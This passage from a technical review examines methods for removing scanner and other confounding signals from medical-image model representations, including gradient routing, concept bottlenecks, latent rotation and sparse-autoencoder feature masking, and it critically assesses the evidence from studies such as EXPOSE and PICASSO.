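| Scanner A, healthy | 50 | (0, 1) | −0.8 |
| Scanner B, ill | 50 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Scanner B, healthy | 450 | (0, 0) | 0.0 |

The score averages 0.1 on both scanners, so it is uncorrelated with them, and its correlation with the diagnosis is exactly 0.6. The first number alone is enough to diagnose everyone correctly, and it would not change if a patient were scanned again on the other machine. But the loss penalizes it because most ill patients were scanned on A, which makes the number correlated with the scanner. The score has a lower loss, but it falls by 0.8 when the same patient moves from B to A. ComBat overcorrects in the same way when the user leaves out the diagnosis. If developers first resample the data so that scanner and diagnosis are unrelated, the limit rises to 1 and the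 first number is the best score.

Liu and colleagues had a different purpose, for which the limit matters less. They wanted to know, as epidemiologists often do, whether an image feature is still associated with an outcome after accounting for confounders.

The team first tested the method on 8,000 artificial images of circles, with brightness as the target and radius as the confounder. Brightness and radius had a correlation of −0.668, so a score uncorrelated with radius could have a correlation of at most 0.744 with brightness. After training, the score's correlation with brightness was 0.743, and its correlation with radius had fallen from 0.668 to 0.013. When the team moved along the learned direction and rebuilt the images, the circles got dimmer but stayed the same size. The images were as sharp as those made without the correction, whereas a method that erased the radius produced blurred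 circles.

On brain scans from the Rotterdam Study, the score's correlation with a measure of cognition fell from 0.48 to 0.03 after correction for age, sex and education. The team concludes that age explained nearly all of the original correlation. On 3D images of children's faces, the correlation with the mother's drinking during pregnancy fell from 0.40 to 0.12, and the correlations with five confounders fell to 0.04 or less.

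These are good results for removing known confounders from a single score. They don't show that scanner effects can be controlled, because all the brain scans came from one machine. The method also deliberately leaves the confounder in the full representation, so a new classifier trained on that representation could use it again.

### Assigning a place before training

Gradient routing also acts during training, but it controls which images can update which part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, replace the output a of a chosen layer with

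m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop leaves a value unchanged but blocks the gradient from flowing back through it. The mask m is 1 where an image may update the network and 0 where it may not. The layer's output is a in either case, so the mask changes only what the network learns.

In one experiment, an autoencoder compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Training on the digits 0–4 could update only one half of these numbers, and training on 5–9 only the other half. A penalty discouraged large values. A separate decoder trained on the 5–9 half alone could rebuild those digits but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

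Another experiment, with a language model, suggests that partial labels may be enough. Cloud and colleagues routed training on the word "California" to a single number inside the model. After training, that number was also associated with related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Raising it made the model write about California. This could help with medical datasets in which only some images have a scanner label.

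The team tested the method on digits, everyday photographs, language models and a simple navigation task. Nobody appears to have published a trial with scanner labels, and adapting the digit experiment would not be straightforward. Each digit image has a single label, such as 3 or 8, but every medical image has both a scanner and a diagnosis. If scanner A's images were routed to one half and scanner B's to the other, each half would learn to detect disease separately. Developers could instead let the scanner loss update one half and the disease loss the other, but that is close to the baseline in Müller and Berens's comparison, where the disease part still encoded the patient's sex.

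A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have defined, such as the presence of a bone spur, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes how a user can correct a wrongly predicted concept and see the diagnosis change. However, someone has to label the concepts in the training images.

In principle, a concept bottleneck model could include the scanner as one of its concepts, and a hospital could set it to the same value for every patient. No published medical model appears to do this, and it might not work. *TRACE* (2026) applies a concept bottleneck to brain tumour MRI and passes several numbers per concept to the final classifier. It warns that these numbers may carry information beyond the concept's value. The numbers for "tumour edge is blurred" might also reflect the scanner's sharpness, so fixing the scanner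 concept might not remove the scanner's influence.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) changes the concepts to test whether a model bypasses its bottleneck, since a model that does should respond less to the changes. The result would be ambiguous for a scanner concept. If the diagnosis stays the same when the user changes the scanner concept, the model could be ignoring the scanner, or the scanner signal could be reaching the diagnosis through the other concepts.

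### Rotating a finished representation

Pan, Seeböck and colleagues (2025), in *Disentanglement of Biological and Technical Factors via Latent Space Rotation*, leave the encoder unchanged and use matched images to find the technical directions in its latent space. Their images are CT scans, for which a computer can turn the same raw measurements into a smooth image with a "soft" kernel or a sharper one with a "hard" kernel, so a matched pair exposes the patient to no extra radiation.

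The team took small patches of lung from 108 patients and represented each as 512 numbers. They subtracted the representations of two patches and trained a linear classifier to tell two kinds of difference apart. In one kind, the patches showed the same place with different kernels, and in the other, different places with the same kernel. The classifier's weights gave the main technical direction. They added the average difference between matched patches and further directions along which the remaining differences varied most, for a total of 10, 30 or 50. If P contains these directions as columns at right angles to each other, the two parts are

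technical part = P Pᵀ z

biological part = z − P Pᵀ z

They then grouped the patches into tissue types. Using the biological part instead of the full representation assigned the same place to the same type under both kernels more often, raising three measures of agreement by an average of 12% to 19%. The method also gave more stable groups than ComBat, adversarial training and two other alternatives.

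The evidence that it separated out the technical signal is weaker. A classifier identified the kernel with 91.6% accuracy from the technical part and 61.4% from the whole representation. The whole can't contain less information than a part calculated from it, so the gap is probably due to how the classifiers were fitted. Pan and colleagues don't report the accuracy from the biological part, which would be more useful.

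They also tested the method, without refitting it, on 102 patients with lung fibrosis, whose scans came from four manufacturers and used 23 kernels. For four of the five numbers of tissue types, tissue profiles from the biological part were more strongly associated with survival than profiles from the full representation, with hazard ratios of 2.22 to 3.40 compared with 1.96 to 2.36. For the fifth, the association was weaker, with a ratio of 1.52 compared with 2.17. This suggests that the edit preserved information about the disease on new scanners, although the study gives no confidence intervals and doesn't check how much scanner signal remained.

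It may be possible to find the directions without matched images. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) applied independent component analysis to the representations of a large cell microscopy model. This method looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. It separated biological variation from batch effects and improved performance on new data. The images came from laboratory experiments, where researchers can spread treatments across batches. In hospital data, scanner and disease may be strongly linked, so the assumption of independence is harder to defend.

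### What a sparse autoencoder does

The methods so far look for a few directions in a list of several hundred numbers, each of which mixes many properties of the image. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into a much longer one in which most entries are zero. Each entry, called a feature, is meant to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a type of cell or a fold in the tissue.

A common version calculates the features h from the representation z and then rebuilds z from them:

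h = ReLU(W₁ (z − b₁) + b₂)

rebuilt z = W₂ h + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ are adjusted in training to minimise

loss = (distance between z and rebuilt z)² + λ × (sum of the features)

The second term favours descriptions with few active features. Suppose z is (1.2, 1.6), and the available features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features could rebuild z with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third could rebuild z alone with a value of 2, so the penalty favours it. If that feature stands for lymphocytes, a developer can remove lymphocytes from the representation by setting one number to zero.

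*Evaluating the Utility of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting a Pathology Foundation Model* found single features that closely followed the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes in an image. It also found that the encoder's deeper layers were more robust to scanner type, so the final representation may not be the best place to look for scanner features.

### Masking scanner features in EXPOSE

*EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find and switch off scanner features. The images showed small round samples of prostate cancer from a hospital in Hamburg, and the task was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years.

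The team scanned 8,141 samples on two machines, an Aperio (scanner A) and a 3DHistech (scanner B). A sparse autoencoder turned each representation of 768 numbers into 3,840 features. A linear classifier learned to tell the two scanners apart, with positive weights for features that indicated scanner B and negative weights for those that indicated scanner A. The team ranked the features from most positive to most negative weight, set the top ones to zero, and trained a relapse classifier on the remaining features from scanner A.

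They tested the classifier on both scanners and on four conditions not used in training. The table gives the AUROC multiplied by 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Test images | Original representation | All sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Scanner B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Different part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
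| Very thin sections | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Very thick sections | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Very long staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Average of the four unseen conditions | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Compared with the original representation, masking 256 features lowered the average on the unseen conditions by 0.39 percentage points, while masking 3,500 raised it by 0.75 points. Results on thin sections were worse than with the original representation no matter how many features the team masked.

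Witte and colleagues conclude that scanner information can be located among the sparse features and that removing it makes predictions more robust. The results support this only weakly. The mask removes 91% of all features, which is hardly precise. Because it started with the features that most indicated scanner B, the 340 left over should be those that most indicated scanner A. The relapse classifier was trained on images from scanner A, an Aperio, and all four unseen conditions also used an Aperio. The best result may therefore have come from keeping the scanner signal that the training and test images shared.

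The largest gain, 2.4 points, was for samples from a different part of the prostate, which had the same scanner, section thickness and staining time as the training images. Because the scanner didn't change, removing a scanner signal can't easily explain this gain. A simpler explanation is that a classifier with 340 inputs overfits less than one with 3,840. Masking 3,500 features at random would help to test this, but the study compares random masks only on a version of the robustness index. That index rose much more when the team chose features by their scanner weights than when it chose them at random.

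Masking more features also didn't have a steady effect. The average on the unseen conditions was 60.9 with no features masked, 60.7 with 64, 61.0 with 256, 60.2 with 1,024 and 61.4 with 2,048. The team tried 13 mask sizes, and 3,500 did best on these same test images, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too high.

The method also had little to repair in this experiment, because AUROC was slightly higher on scanner B than on scanner A even with the original representation. Predicted probabilities may still have shifted between the scanners, as they did in Thiringer and colleagues' study, but AUROC would not show this. The relapse classifier was trained on data from only one scanner, so it couldn't have learned the scanner as a shortcut. Witte and colleagues don't report whether a new classifier could still identify the scanner after masking, and they didn't test a third scanner.

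### Switching off tissue folds in PICASSO

Sparse features have worked better against a confounder that is easy to see. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (June 2026), Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues introduced PICASSO, a sparse autoencoder trained on more than 120 million patches from 32 cancer types in TCGA. It turns the 1,280-number version of Virchow2's representation of each patch into 40,960 features and keeps only the 30 most active. Representations rebuilt from those 30 features retain more than 80% of the variation in the originals.

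The team also trained an image generator to draw a patch of tissue from its representation, so they could change a feature's value and see how the image changed. For example, increasing a lymphocyte feature filled the drawn tissue with lymphocytes.

The team labelled 1,000 folded and 1,000 clean patches by hand to find features for tissue folds, which are an accident of slide preparation. They picked out candidates with a classifier that was penalised for using more features. They then varied each candidate and kept five that made folds appear or disappear in the generated images. Switching off two of these removed the fold in more than 80 of 100 test images, as judged by eye, without visibly changing the surrounding tissue.

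They then deliberately trained a tumour classifier on data containing a shortcut: folds appeared with normal tissue. In the test data, folds appeared with tumours instead. The classifier found 99.0% of tumours in validation images that followed the training pattern but only 61.2% in the test images. Switching off the five features at test time, without retraining, raised the test figure to 95.0%.

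This is the clearest example here of a located confounder that developers could control. Editing a handful of features corrected an already trained classifier that had learned the shortcut. But the team reports only the share of tumours found, so the effect on false alarms is unknown. They also used generated images to judge whether the folds had been removed, and these may look clean even if the representation still contains traces that a classifier could use.

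Folds are also an easier target than scanners. A fold is a distinct object that appears in only some patches, which is the kind of thing a sparse feature can represent. A scanner affects every patch, so its signal may be spread over thousands of features that also describe tissue. Kim and colleagues did not test scanner features.

### Features that predict the scanner and features that affect the diagnosis

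Both studies began by looking for features that predict the confounder. But these features don't necessarily affect the model's diagnosis, just as a probe that identifies the scanner doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

Suppose one feature has a value of 5 on scanner A and 0 on scanner B, but the disease classifier gives it a weight of zero. It predicts the scanner perfectly, yet switching it off changes no diagnosis. Another feature averages 1.2 on scanner A and 1.0 on scanner B and varies a lot between patients, so it predicts the scanner poorly. Because the classifier gives it a weight of 3, it still makes the average disease score 0.6 higher on scanner A than on scanner B.

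Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, measured this gap in language models. In one example, a model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top feature in a standard ranking barely changed that probability, while switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

They compared two ways of predicting what happens when a single feature is switched off. One uses a probe, which measures how the feature and the output vary together across ordinary inputs. The other uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in the model's internal numbers:

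predicted effect = average of (edit · gradient of the output)

Among features that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in only 17% to 35%. The paper also proves that if an edit moves a representation in a direction in which the observed representations never vary, observations alone generally can't reveal the edit's effect. The experiments didn't use medical images, but the proof doesn't depend on what kind of data the model processes.

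*ICON decomposition* (2026) analysed many recorded factors together to examine a network that estimates a person's age from a brain MRI scan. It attributed the final layer mainly to age and found scanner-related factors only in early layers. A probe on the same network, however, flagged scanner settings, body mass index, employment status and several other factors. If the joint analysis is right, a developer who relied on the probe and edited the scanner direction in the final layer would have changed very little.

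The objection applies to EXPOSE, which chose features only by how well they predicted the scanner. Masking up to 128 scanner features changed the AUROC by less than 0.2 points on any average, which is not surprising because the features that mattered most for relapse mostly had small scanner weights. The objection applies less to PICASSO, whose team varied each candidate before choosing it and then measured how the edit changed the classifier's output.

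The right choice of features also depends on what the developer wants to fix. When correcting a finished classifier, the developer only needs to address the features through which the scanner changes its output. If other teams will train new classifiers on the representation, any feature that predicts the scanner is a risk.

For a finished linear classifier, matched scans would allow a more direct search. For each feature, a developer could calculate

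contribution = (value on scanner A − value on scanner B) × weight in the disease classifier

The contributions of all the features add up to the difference between the disease scores for two scans of the same tissue. In the example above, the feature that predicts the scanner perfectly contributes nothing, and the one that predicts it poorly contributes 0.6. The 8,141 samples that Witte and colleagues scanned on both machines would be enough to try this calculation.
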